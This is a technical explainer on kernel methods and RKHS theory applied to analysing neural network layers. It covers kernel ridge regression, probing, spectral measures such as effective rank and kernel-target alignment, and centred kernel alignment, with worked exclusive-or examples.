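# Reproducing kernel Hilbert space methods for analysing neural network representations

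## What is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and how does a network layer give rise to one?

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. A layer with 768 units maps every network input x, such as an image or a piece of text, to a vector h(x) of 768 numbers, which is the layer's representation of x. Individual coordinates seldom have an obvious meaning, so researchers often study the geometry of all the vectors together. They examine which inputs have nearby vectors and what a simple further computation could recover from the vectors' positions.

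A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are, and each kernel defines a space of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Mathematicians developed the theory in the first half of the twentieth century to study differential and integral equations. The theory applies to neural networks because every layer defines a kernel, the dot product h(x)·h(x′) of its activations on two inputs. General results about kernels therefore apply to the layer, including some exact results about which functions a later computation can obtain from it.

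### Kernels, feature maps and Gram matrices

Not every similarity score is a kernel. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, start from the requirement that

k(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩,

where Φ sends each input to a vector and the angle brackets stand for an inner product, the general form of the dot product. Φ is the feature map, and its vectors may have infinitely many coordinates. For a finite set of inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the n × n table K with entries Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the Gram matrix. Most kernel algorithms need to know nothing else about the inputs.

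It is possible to recognise a kernel without finding Φ first. A symmetric function k is positive definite if, for every choice of inputs and of real numbers c₁, …, cₙ,

Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0.

Any inner product of features passes this test, because the sum equals the squared length of the vector Σᵢ cᵢΦ(xᵢ). Conversely, every symmetric function that passes is the inner product of some features. The usual term for this property in linear algebra textbooks is "positive semidefinite". In the kernel literature, "strictly positive definite" means that the sum, over distinct inputs, is zero only when every cᵢ is zero. Ordinary distance fails the test. For two points one unit apart, the table has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so c = (1, −1) gives a sum of −2.

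The simplest example is the linear kernel x·x′, whose feature map leaves the input unchanged. Raising it to a power p gives a polynomial kernel, whose features are all the ordered products of p coordinates. With two coordinates and p = 2, the feature vector is (x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁, x₂²). With 768 coordinates it has 589,824 entries, but computing (x·x′)² takes only one dot product and one squaring. Computing a kernel without constructing the feature vectors is called the kernel trick. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²) equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, more slowly for larger widths σ.

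### From a kernel to a space of functions

With one input x′ fixed, k(x′, ·) is a function of the other input that measures its similarity to x′. The RKHS is built from weighted sums of such functions, f = Σᵢ cᵢ k(xᵢ, ·). If g is another such sum, with coefficients dⱼ on inputs zⱼ, the inner product of f and g is ΣᵢΣⱼ cᵢdⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ). Adding the limits of all convergent sequences of these sums gives a Hilbert space, which is a vector space that has an inner product and contains all such limits. *Theory of reproducing kernels* (Aronszajn, 1950) gave this theory its general form, drawing on work by Stanisław Zaremba from 1907 and by E. H. Moore. By the Moore–Aronszajn theorem, each positive definite kernel has exactly one RKHS, and vice versa.

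The word "reproducing" refers to the property

f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩,

which holds for every function f in the space and every input x. To evaluate f at x is to take its inner product with a known element of the space. Many familiar function spaces lack this property. Rosasco (2025), in *Learning functions, operators and dynamical systems with kernels*, gives the example of the square-integrable functions. Two of them that differ at a single point count as the same element, so the norm there has no hold on the value at any particular x.

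In an RKHS it does. The RKHS norm of f is ‖f‖ = √⟨f, f⟩, and the reproducing property implies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖.

A function with a small norm therefore cannot change much between two inputs whose features lie close together. The norm measures complexity in this sense, and always relative to a kernel, so the same function can be smooth under one kernel and rough under another.

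Rosasco gives a second description of an RKHS that is more useful for networks. For any feature map Φ, all functions of the form f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ make up the RKHS of the kernel ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩. Several weight vectors may produce the same function, so the norm of f is defined as the length of the shortest w that produces it. With the four quadratic features above, w = (0, 1, 0, 0) and w = (0, ½, ½, 0) both produce x₁x₂. The first has squared length 1 and the second has squared length ½, which is the smallest possible, so the squared norm of x₁x₂ under this kernel is ½.

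### Why n numbers are enough

Learning with a kernel means picking a function from the RKHS that fits n labelled examples and does not have too large a norm. Since the space may have infinitely many dimensions, a direct search looks hopeless. The representer theorem removes the difficulty. Suppose the quantity to minimise is some error that depends on f only through its values f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), plus a strictly increasing function of ‖f‖. Then every minimiser has the form

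f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x),

where the sum runs over the training inputs alone. What remains is a search for the n numbers α₁, …, αₙ.

The proof splits any candidate f into a part built from the functions k(xᵢ, ·) and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, the remainder's value at xᵢ is its inner product with k(xᵢ, ·), which is zero. The remainder therefore changes no prediction on the training inputs and only adds to the norm, so a minimiser cannot have a nonzero remainder. George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba proved the first version of the theorem, for squared error. *A Generalized Representer Theorem* (Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola, 2001) extended it to arbitrary error functions.

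Kernel ridge regression minimises the mean squared error plus λ‖f‖², so the n numbers solve a linear system. The solution is α = (K + nλI)⁻¹y, where y is the vector of labels and I is the identity matrix. Computing it exactly takes time of order n³ and memory of order n². For 100,000 inputs, K has ten billion entries. A common remedy is the Nyström approximation, which restricts the sum to M of the training inputs and, as Rosasco shows, reduces the time to order nM² + M³.

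### Exclusive-or by hand

Exclusive-or is about the smallest task on which the choice of kernel determines whether a kernel method can fit the labels. The inputs are the four corners (±1, ±1) of a square, and the label is the product x₁x₂, which is +1 where the coordinates agree and −1 where they differ. The linear kernel gives the following Gram matrix:

| x·x′ | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | Label y |
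|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Multiplying the matrix K by the label vector y gives zero, since the first row gives 2·1 − 2·1 = 0 and the other rows also give zero. So yᵀKy, the squared length of the vector Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, is zero, and the vector itself must be zero. Every weight vector w therefore satisfies Σᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) = 0. But if a linear readout (a weighted sum of the coordinates) had the right sign at all four corners, every term of that sum would be positive, so no such readout exists. Adding a constant offset does not help, because the labels sum to zero and the offset cancels from the sum.

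Squaring every entry of the table gives the Gram matrix K of (x·x′)². The first row of K times y is 4 + 4 = 8, the second row times y is −8, and the full product is Ky = 8y. The label vector y is therefore an eigenvector of K, meaning that K only stretches it, and its eigenvalue is 8, so α = y/8 solves Kα = y. The resulting function, ⅛ Σᵢ yᵢ(x·xᵢ)², expands to exactly x₁x₂. Its squared norm is αᵀKα = yᵀy/8 = 4/8 = 0.5, which matches the squared length of the shortest weight vector found earlier.

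The linear and squared kernels give rise to different spaces of functions, so the squared kernel is not simply the more powerful of the two. Reporting the first coordinate, with labels (1, 1, −1, −1), seems an easier task, and the linear kernel handles it with w = (1, 0). The squared kernel (x·x′)² cannot do it, because it gives x and −x identical features, which makes the product Ky zero. The kernel (x·x′ + 1)² can represent both kinds of function, since its features include all products of up to two coordinates.

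### The space that a layer defines

If we use the layer itself as the feature map, Φ(x) = h(x), we get the layer kernel, k(x, x′) = h(x)·h(x′). By the feature-map description of an RKHS, the space of this kernel consists of all functions of the form w·h(x), which are exactly the functions a linear readout can extract from the layer. The norm of such a function is the smallest ‖w‖ among the readout weight vectors w that produce it.

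For a layer with p units, the space has at most p dimensions because the readout weights have p coordinates. It has fewer if the activation of one unit is always a weighted sum of the others. Including an offset in the readout adds at most one dimension.

A layer of four rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, can allow a linear readout to compute exclusive-or. The units receive x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. At each corner of the square, exactly one unit is active, with value 2. The Gram matrix of the layer kernel is therefore 4 times the identity, and the readout (½, ½, −½, −½) produces exclusive-or with squared norm 1. Every other assignment of ±1 to the corners also has squared norm 1, because the kernel is zero for any two different corners.

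Someone had to choose those four units, but random weights would have done too. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, worked out the kernel that a layer with random Gaussian weights approaches as its width grows. For ReLUs, scaled so that k(x, x) = 1, it is

(√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ)ρ)/π,

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. For the corners of the square this gives 1 for a corner with itself, 1/π (about 0.32) for neighbouring corners and 0 for opposite ones. Exclusive-or then has eigenvalue 1 − 2/π and squared norm of about 11, against 4 for the first coordinate. A wide untrained layer already contains exclusive-or, but at a higher price than a single coordinate.

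A function belongs to the space if the layer makes it linearly available, and its norm indicates how prominent it is in the layer's geometry. The norm can change even when membership does not. For example, dividing one unit's activations by 100 leaves the set of functions available to a readout unchanged, but a readout that depends on that unit now needs 100 times the weight on it, so the norm of the function it computes may rise sharply. Doubling all activations divides every squared norm by four, so comparing norms across layers makes sense only after some normalisation.

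This applies to probes, the classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a labelled concept. A linear probe trained on squared error with a penalty on its squared weights is kernel ridge regression with the layer kernel. One can solve for the p weights or the n coefficients, whichever is fewer, and get the same function. If the activation vectors are linearly independent, which is possible only when there are no more inputs than units, the Gram matrix is invertible and a linear readout can fit any set of labels exactly, including random ones. A perfect fit to 1,000 sentences in a layer of 4,096 units may therefore be no evidence that the layer represents the concept, so the probe needs to be tested on inputs that were not used to train it.

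### Kernels on top of activations, and kernels of gradients

The second kind of kernel in this field is a nonlinear kernel applied to the activations, most often the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²/2σ²). The space can become infinite-dimensional only at this step. Hofmann and colleagues note that the Gaussian kernel is strictly positive definite, so the functions corresponding to any number of distinct activation vectors are linearly independent, and no finite-dimensional space can contain them all. Pérez-Rosero, Salazar-Dubois and colleagues (2025), in *Notes on Kernel Methods*, describe the members of this space as limits of finite sums of Gaussian bumps.

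Such a kernel can fit any labels on any finite set of distinct activation vectors, so showing that some function in the space separates two classes is not informative. The evidence has to come from the function's norm and its performance on new inputs. The norm strongly favours smooth functions, because it weights each frequency in f by a factor that grows exponentially with the square of the frequency. The effect is mild in the four-corners example, where the Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs with σ = 2 gives the first coordinate a squared norm of about 6.3 and exclusive-or one of about 26. No kernel on activations can separate inputs that the layer has mapped to the same vector.

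The third kernel uses gradients instead of activations. The gradient for an input describes how the network's output would change with a small change in each weight, and the kernel is the inner product of the gradients for two inputs. For a network of finite size, this is the empirical neural tangent kernel (empirical NTK), which describes how a training step on one input changes the output on another. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) states that the kernel of the last hidden layer governs training when only the final readout changes, and the NTK governs it when all weights change.

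The layer kernel is also called the "conjugate kernel", but papers use the term differently. In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective*, it means the kernel of a randomly initialised network. *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) applies it to the Gram matrix of the last hidden layer, both at initialisation and during training, and *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) also builds its Gram matrix from the final layer's features. The difference matters because a result about random weights may not hold after training.

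### From building predictors to studying networks

Machine learning first used kernels to make predictions. Hofmann and colleagues trace the idea to Aizerman and colleagues, who used kernels in a convergence proof, and to Boser and colleagues, who used them to build the forerunner of the support vector machine. For some years kernel machines competed with neural networks. Even work that combined the two often aimed at better prediction. In 2009, for example, Cho and Saul expressed deep architectures as kernels so that they could train a large-margin classifier.

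Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, used kernels to analyse a trained network. They applied a Gaussian kernel to the raw input and then to the activations of each layer in turn, and used the leading eigenvectors of each Gram matrix to measure how well the kernel suited the task. The Gaussian kernel is useful for this comparison because it builds in few assumptions. It favours functions that give nearby points the same label, and it cannot efficiently express that a shifted or partly hidden object is still the same object. If the kernel suits the task better at one layer than at the layer before, the improvement comes from what the network computed between them.

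The procedure needs only a vector of responses to each input, so the responses can also come from a brain. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) extended the same kind of analysis to the inferior temporal cortex, a region that primates use to recognise objects. Using a few thousand images, it compared the cortex with trained networks by how well kernel regression on each set of responses solved a recognition task.

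## What does the spectrum of a layer's kernel show?

The spectrum of a Gram matrix is the list of its eigenvalues. For a layer kernel, it gives the variance of the activations along a set of perpendicular directions, and it determines how large a readout weight each function of the inputs needs. It also helps predict how many labelled examples a kernel method needs to learn a function. It is less clear whether the spectrum shows what the network itself relies on, and experiments on language models give reasons to doubt that it does.

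### Kernel principal component analysis and Mercer's theorem

Most spectral analyses start by subtracting the mean feature vector from every feature vector. This centring requires only the Gram matrix K:

K_c = HKH, with H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ,

where 1 is a column of n ones. Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) then splits the centred matrix into

K_c = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ, with λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0,

where the eigenvectors uᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Each uᵢ assigns a number to every input, so it is a function on the inputs, and λᵢ/n is the variance of the feature vectors along the matching direction. For the layer kernel, this is ordinary principal component analysis of the activations. For a Gaussian kernel, the directions lie in an infinite-dimensional space, but the n × n matrix still gives every input's coordinates along them.

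The eigenvectors describe only the n inputs in the sample. Mercer's theorem, which James Mercer proved in 1909, gives the version for a whole population of inputs. For a continuous kernel on a bounded, closed domain it states that

k(x, x′) = Σᵢ ηᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′),

where the eigenvalues ηᵢ are never negative. The eigenfunctions φᵢ each have a mean square of 1 over the input distribution, and the average product of any two of them is zero. As the sample grows, λᵢ/n approaches ηᵢ. Montavon and colleagues relied on a result by Mikio Braun that the error of this estimate is roughly proportional to the eigenvalue itself, so a fairly small sample already gives the leading part of the spectrum well.

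### Eigenvalues and the cost of a readout

Any function in the RKHS is a weighted sum f = Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ, and its squared norm is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ aᵢ²/ηᵢ.

The smaller an eigenfunction's eigenvalue, therefore, the larger the readout weight needed to produce it. If ηᵢ is zero, no readout can produce φᵢ. Exclusive-or under the squared kernel has λ = 8 on four inputs, so η = 8/4 = 2 and the squared norm is ½, as before.

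Penalising the norm causes larger errors on functions that need a larger norm to fit. On the training inputs, ridge regression multiplies the part of the labels along uᵢ by λᵢ/(λᵢ + δ), where λᵢ is the eigenvalue and δ is the ridge term (nλ in the earlier formula for kernel ridge regression). For the wide random ReLU layer on the four corners, the first coordinate has eigenvalue 1 and exclusive-or has eigenvalue 0.36. With δ = 1, the fit recovers half of the first coordinate but only about 27% of exclusive-or. With δ = 0, it recovers both exactly. A function with a small eigenvalue thus takes large weights to fit, which matters only if something penalises large weights or the labels are noisy.

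### Participation ratio and kernel-target alignment

Researchers often reduce the spectrum to a single number. The participation ratio,

(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

estimates how many directions share the variance. It equals 1 if one direction carries everything and d if d directions carry equal amounts. For eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1 it is 10²/66, or about 1.5, although the data occupy three dimensions. The effective rank has the same purpose. It divides each eigenvalue by their sum, takes the entropy of the resulting shares and exponentiates it, which gives about 1.9 for the same three eigenvalues. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that the two can differ when many small eigenvalues add up to a sizeable total, because the entropy is more sensitive to them.

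Neither number involves a task. Kernel-target alignment, which Nello Cristianini and colleagues introduced in 2001, compares the Gram matrix with the labels. For labels of ±1 it is

A = yᵀKy / (n‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the cosine of the angle between K and the matrix yyᵀ, whose entries are 1 for two inputs with the same label and −1 otherwise.

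For exclusive-or under the squared kernel, Ky = 8y, so yᵀKy = 32. The matrix has eight entries of 4 and eight of 0, so ‖K‖ = √128, or about 11.3, and the alignment is 32/(4 × 11.3), or about 0.71. The alignment is below 1 only because the constant function is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 8. Centring K removes this component and leaves K_c = 2yyᵀ, which has an alignment of exactly 1.

Alignment is higher when more of the kernel's variance lies along the labels. If the centred kernel has eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, labels along the first eigenvector have an alignment of 0.98, and labels along either of the others have 0.12. An unpenalised linear readout would fit all three sets of labels equally well.

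### Why eigenvalues predict learning curves

Theoretical support for the spectrum is strongest in kernel regression, where it predicts the error on new inputs. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) explain this in *The Eigenlearning Framework* using a quantity they call "learnability". If kernel ridge regression is trained on n values of a target function f with a mean square of 1, and its prediction is f̂, then the learnability of f is the average of f(x)f̂(x) over the input distribution. For an eigenfunction, it lies between 0, when the method has learned nothing, and 1.

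The learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal target functions sum to exactly n when the ridge term δ is zero, and to less than n otherwise. This conservation law is exact for every kernel and every sample with an invertible Gram matrix. It holds because f̂ depends linearly on the labels, and the learnabilities sum to the trace of K(K + δI)⁻¹. That trace is Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + δ), where the λᵢ are now the n eigenvalues of the uncentred K, and each term is 1 when δ = 0 and less than 1 otherwise. No kernel can therefore be good for every target function, and a kernel that is better for one function must be worse for others.

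The eigenvalues determine how the kernel divides this budget. To a good approximation, the learnability of φᵢ is

Lᵢ = ηᵢ/(ηᵢ + κ),

where κ is the number that solves Σᵢ Lᵢ + δ/κ = n. As n grows, κ falls, and the method learns each eigenfunction at about the point where κ drops below its eigenvalue. Applied to the toy spectrum 8, 1, 1 without a ridge term, the formula gives learnabilities of 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18 after one example, and 0.91, 0.55 and 0.55 after two. For a target with coefficients aᵢ and label noise of variance ε², the expected squared error on new inputs is

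[n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²)] · [Σᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)²aᵢ² + ε²].

The factor in front measures overfitting. It becomes very large when the kernel spends its whole budget on the first n eigenfunctions.

The error on an eigenfunction can therefore be larger with a few examples than with none. Without a ridge term, this happens if the eigenfunction's share of the total variance is below 1/(2 × participation ratio), because the method wrongly fits it with functions that have larger eigenvalues. In the toy spectrum, this applies to both of the smaller eigenvalues.

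Unlike the conservation law, these formulas are not rigorous, because they treat the kernel's features as if they were independent Gaussian variables. They still matched experiments on circles, hypercubes and spheres, and on two-class versions of the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, for both kernel regression and trained networks 500 units wide. They predict that some functions are hard to learn, including parity, which has a very small eigenvalue under common kernels.

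The theory assumes that the kernel was chosen without using the labels. A trained layer's kernel violates this assumption if the regression reuses the network's training data, because training has already fitted the kernel to those labels.

### Early experiments on image networks

Two studies, both now mainly of historical interest, tested whether training moves a task into the leading kernel principal components. Montavon and colleagues kept the first d components at each layer, fitted a linear classifier to them and plotted its error against d. They chose the width of the Gaussian kernel separately for each d, which removed the effect of the overall scale of the activations. The theory behind the method is that a smooth target lies mostly in the leading components, while label noise spreads evenly over all components.

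The experiments used three types of network, trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and 10,000 greyscale CIFAR images: a plain multilayer network, one with unsupervised pretraining, and a convolutional network. In all of them, later layers needed fewer components to reach a given error, but the architectures differed in where this improvement occurred. On MNIST, most of it occurred in the first layers of the plain network, whereas more of it occurred in the last layers of the other two. When the training task was instead to detect whether an image was upside down, only the pretrained and convolutional networks developed early layers that were also better for recognising the object.

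Canatar and Pehlevan (2022), in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, followed the layer kernel itself through training. They trained residual networks with 11 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 under 48 combinations of settings and kept the 36 runs with a training accuracy above 95%. Because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, they replaced yyᵀ with a matrix of inner products between the label vectors, then centred both this matrix and the kernel. The kernel's alignment with the labels rose from layer to layer, while its alignment with the raw images fell.

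They also tracked cumulative power, the share of the target that lies in the leading eigenfunctions. For squared error on the training inputs, Montavon and colleagues' curve is essentially one minus this share. In the best network, which reached 94.7% test accuracy, the last two layers began with 512 and 256 sizeable eigenvalues and ended with about ten, the number of classes. In the worst network, which reached 58.2% test accuracy, both layers kept their high rank.

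But high alignment did not guarantee good generalisation. One network had an alignment of nearly 1 in its last two layers on the training images but only 75.2% test accuracy. Momentum, an optimiser setting, had a correlation of 0.82 with alignment on test images but only 0.45 with test accuracy. Alignment on test images, averaged over all layers, predicted accuracy best, with a correlation of 0.92. That figure comes from 36 variants of one architecture on one dataset, so it may not hold for other networks.

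### The same measures on language models

Language models do not show the same steady concentration. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured the effective rank of the last token's representation at successive checkpoints of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. The effective rank collapsed early in training, grew two- to threefold, then shrank again. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, rose mostly during the final contraction. In a separate set of models, supervised fine-tuning and preference training raised the effective rank, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered it.

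A small linear model reproduced all three phases, provided that some output classes were much more common than others and that the representation had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are much more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the width of a layer. The ten-class image networks did not meet both, which may be why their spectra could settle at one direction per class.

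Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and a comparison across models suggests caution. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings. They focused on the weight matrix that converts the final representation into token scores. Its effective rank depended strongly on batch size and weight decay, and did not reliably predict performance. The spectrum of the final representation hardly varied between training setups and did not explain differences in performance either. These models are far smaller than most that Li and colleagues studied, so the phases within a training run may well be real. But if one model has a higher effective rank than another, that is only weak evidence that it is better.

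A summary of the spectrum also does not show what the directions encode. *Style or Content?* (2026) trains classifiers of writing style on English Bible translations, varying how much content the styles share. The participation ratio of the classifiers' representations stayed close to 1 at every level of overlap, even as information about content became harder to recover.

The closest successor to the test by Montavon and colleagues is in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), where Dai, Gao and colleagues probed the leading components of language models' activations. They gave the models sequences of symbols from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose unseen state determines which symbols are likely. They projected each layer's activations onto their top principal components, looked for the quantities that known prediction algorithms would compute, and intervened on what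 they found. The relevant signals were low-dimensional and affected the predictions. Some earlier layers contained the same information, but later layers did not use it, so a signal in the leading components may have no effect on the output.

### Dependence on inputs and scale

A kernel's spectrum depends on both the layer and the set of inputs. In the exclusive-or example, if the two coordinates agree on 90% of inputs instead of half, the centred eigenvalue of x₁x₂ under the squared kernel falls from 2 to 0.72, even though the kernel is the same.

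With language models, researchers must also choose which tokens to include. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes in 1,024 image captions. They measured the centred alignment between the model's kernel and the kernel of a vision model that had processed the images. With the same network and captions, averaging the activations over the generated tokens gave an alignment of 0.410, and averaging over the prompt's tokens gave 0.184.

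Scale causes a more serious problem. Multiplying all activations by the same constant leaves the participation ratio and the alignment unchanged, but multiplying only some of them can change both. For the four corners of the square, the linear kernel has two equal eigenvalues, so the participation ratio is 2. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold makes one eigenvalue 100 times the other and lowers the participation ratio to 1.02, even though a readout can still compute the same functions.

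Real language models contain such stretched directions because they produce "massive activations", extremely large values in a few units at a few tokens, often the first token of the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single principal component carried 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. In Llama-3.1-8B the share was 97%, which forces the participation ratio below 1.07 however the remaining variance is spread over the thousands of other directions. Centring does not remove the effect, because the large values occur at only some tokens. Leaving out the first token reduced the share to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

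A high percentage of explained variance can therefore mean little. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations from a small number of learned features. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the reconstruction captured 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the leading component. Spectra of language models are hard to interpret unless researchers report how they treated these outliers. Wang and colleagues, for example, clipped extreme values and scaled every vector to length 1 before computing any kernel.

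### When low-variance directions matter

The effect of a direction on a network's output depends on its variance and on how sensitive the later layers are to it. A ridge penalty discourages a probe from using directions with small eigenvalues, but the later layers are not subject to that penalty and can give a low-variance direction a large weight. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. After its third block, 2 of 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance. Keeping only the top 8 dimensions in blocks 3 to 8 preserved about 95% of the variance but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 dimensions preserved 99.9% of the variance, but perplexity was still 145.

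Part of that damage could come from feeding later blocks unnatural activations. Li and colleagues tested both removing the directions with the most variance and keeping only those directions, which makes their result more convincing. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, OLMo-2-7B had an accuracy of 0.970. Removing the top 10 directions left it at 0.966, while keeping only those 10 reduced it to 0.155. Removing the top 50 had no effect on accuracy.

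Probes have found specific information in low-variance directions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the share of variance along the direction that best separates true from false statements. That share was between 0.5% and 1.2% in five of nine tasks, though it reached 29% in one. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on one dataset and then on another. A linear probe could identify which dataset an item came from using the model's activations, but the two groups overlapped completely in a plot of the first two principal components.

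How much variance a feature explains may partly reflect how simple it is. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) examined networks trained to compute several features of their input at once, and found that simple, linear features tend to take up more of the representation than complex ones, even when the network computes both. An analysis that keeps only the leading components may therefore miss the complex features. Lampinen (2025) discusses the consequences for neuroscience in *Representation biases*.

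*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compared language models with a vision model by checking whether a caption and its image had the same nearest neighbours. For most models, keeping only the leading components that held 40% of the variance preserved or slightly improved the agreement, and only much stronger compression destroyed it. The discarded low-variance directions therefore contributed little to the agreement, though the language models may still have needed them to predict text, which the comparison did not test.

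## How do kernels compare two representations, and what does the score mean?

Two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data often reach similar accuracy, yet their activations can look very different. Researchers can still compare their layers using kernels. The usual measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), scores how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs, from 0 to 1. With a linear kernel, the score equals the average agreement between readouts from the two layers over random tasks. This gives the score an exact meaning, but often not the one a researcher wants, because nearly all of those tasks are uninteresting.

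### Why units have no one-to-one match

The order of units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. If two units swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that the hidden units of different networks therefore have no natural correspondence. This makes it unsound to compare two layers by matching unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.

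*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses soft matching, which finds the best one-to-one pairing of units when the layers have equal width. But a unit's best partner may still be a poor match. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for partners across five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random seeds, using activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they took the highest correlation with any neuron in another copy and subtracted the corresponding value for a randomly rotated layer. This excess was above 0.5 for only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in the medium-sized model and about 4% of neurons in the small model. The threshold is arbitrary, but most neurons had no close counterpart, even though the models shared an architecture and training data.

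The layers may still contain much the same information in a different mixture. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues tested this in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) by joining the first part of one image network to the last part of another with a single affine map (a linear map plus an offset). After they trained only this map, the combined ResNet-20 networks came close to full accuracy at most layers and kept 80% of it at the worst. They also tried maps with most weights set to zero, so that each unit drew on only a few units of the other network. With 80% to 90% of the weights at zero, maps fitted to the activations alone failed badly, while maps trained on the task did better.

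Gram matrices make it possible to compare two layers whose units do not correspond. If X is a table with one row of activations for each of n inputs, the layer kernel's Gram matrix is K = XXᵀ, which is n × n whatever the width of the layer. When two networks receive the same inputs, entry (i, j) of each matrix compares input i with input j, so the matrices can be compared entry by entry. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes this as a common way to avoid matching units, and says that the choice of kernel determines which changes to the activations leave the comparison unaffected.

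### From Gram matrices to CKA

Let K and L be the Gram matrices of two layers on the same n inputs. The first step is to centre both, as in kernel PCA, which gives K_c and L_c. Without centring, an offset shared by all activations would add a large constant to every entry, and almost any two layers would look alike.

The second step multiplies the centred matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. This gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

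HSIC(K, L) = tr(K_c L_c)/(n − 1)².

For layer kernels, HSIC can also be read in terms of individual units. If X and Y are the centred activations, tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX, so HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every unit of one layer and every unit of the other. For layers of 512 and 768 units, that is 393,216 squared covariances, and the units don't need to be matched across layers.

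Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced HSIC in 2005 as a test of statistical independence. With a Gaussian kernel, its population value is zero only if the two sets of variables are independent, whereas zero with a linear kernel means only that no unit in one layer covaries with any unit in the other.

HSIC grows with the size of the activations, so the last step divides that out:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

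Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine of the angle between the two centred kernel matrices, treated as lists of n² numbers. It cannot be negative, because centred kernel matrices have no negative eigenvalues. Statisticians have known the linear version since the 1970s as the RV coefficient. If one of the kernel matrices is the label matrix yyᵀ, CKA becomes the centred form of kernel-target alignment. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts CKA among the most widely used measures for comparing networks.

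We can compute CKA by hand for the four corners of the square from the exclusive-or example. Let u = (1, 1, −1, −1) be the first coordinate of the four inputs and v = (1, −1, 1, −1) the second. Both already have mean zero, so they need no centring. Suppose one layer has a single unit with activations u and another has a single unit with activations v. Their Gram matrices are uuᵀ and vvᵀ, and the sum of the products of their corresponding entries is (u·v)² = 0, so the CKA is 0.

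Now suppose that the first layer has two units, u and v, and the second has only u. Their Gram matrices are uuᵀ + vvᵀ and uuᵀ. The entrywise product of the two matrices sums to (u·u)² = 16, and their lengths are √32 and 4. The CKA is therefore 16/(√32 × 4), or about 0.71, when the second layer keeps half of the first layer's variance exactly and loses the rest.

### What changes the score and what does not

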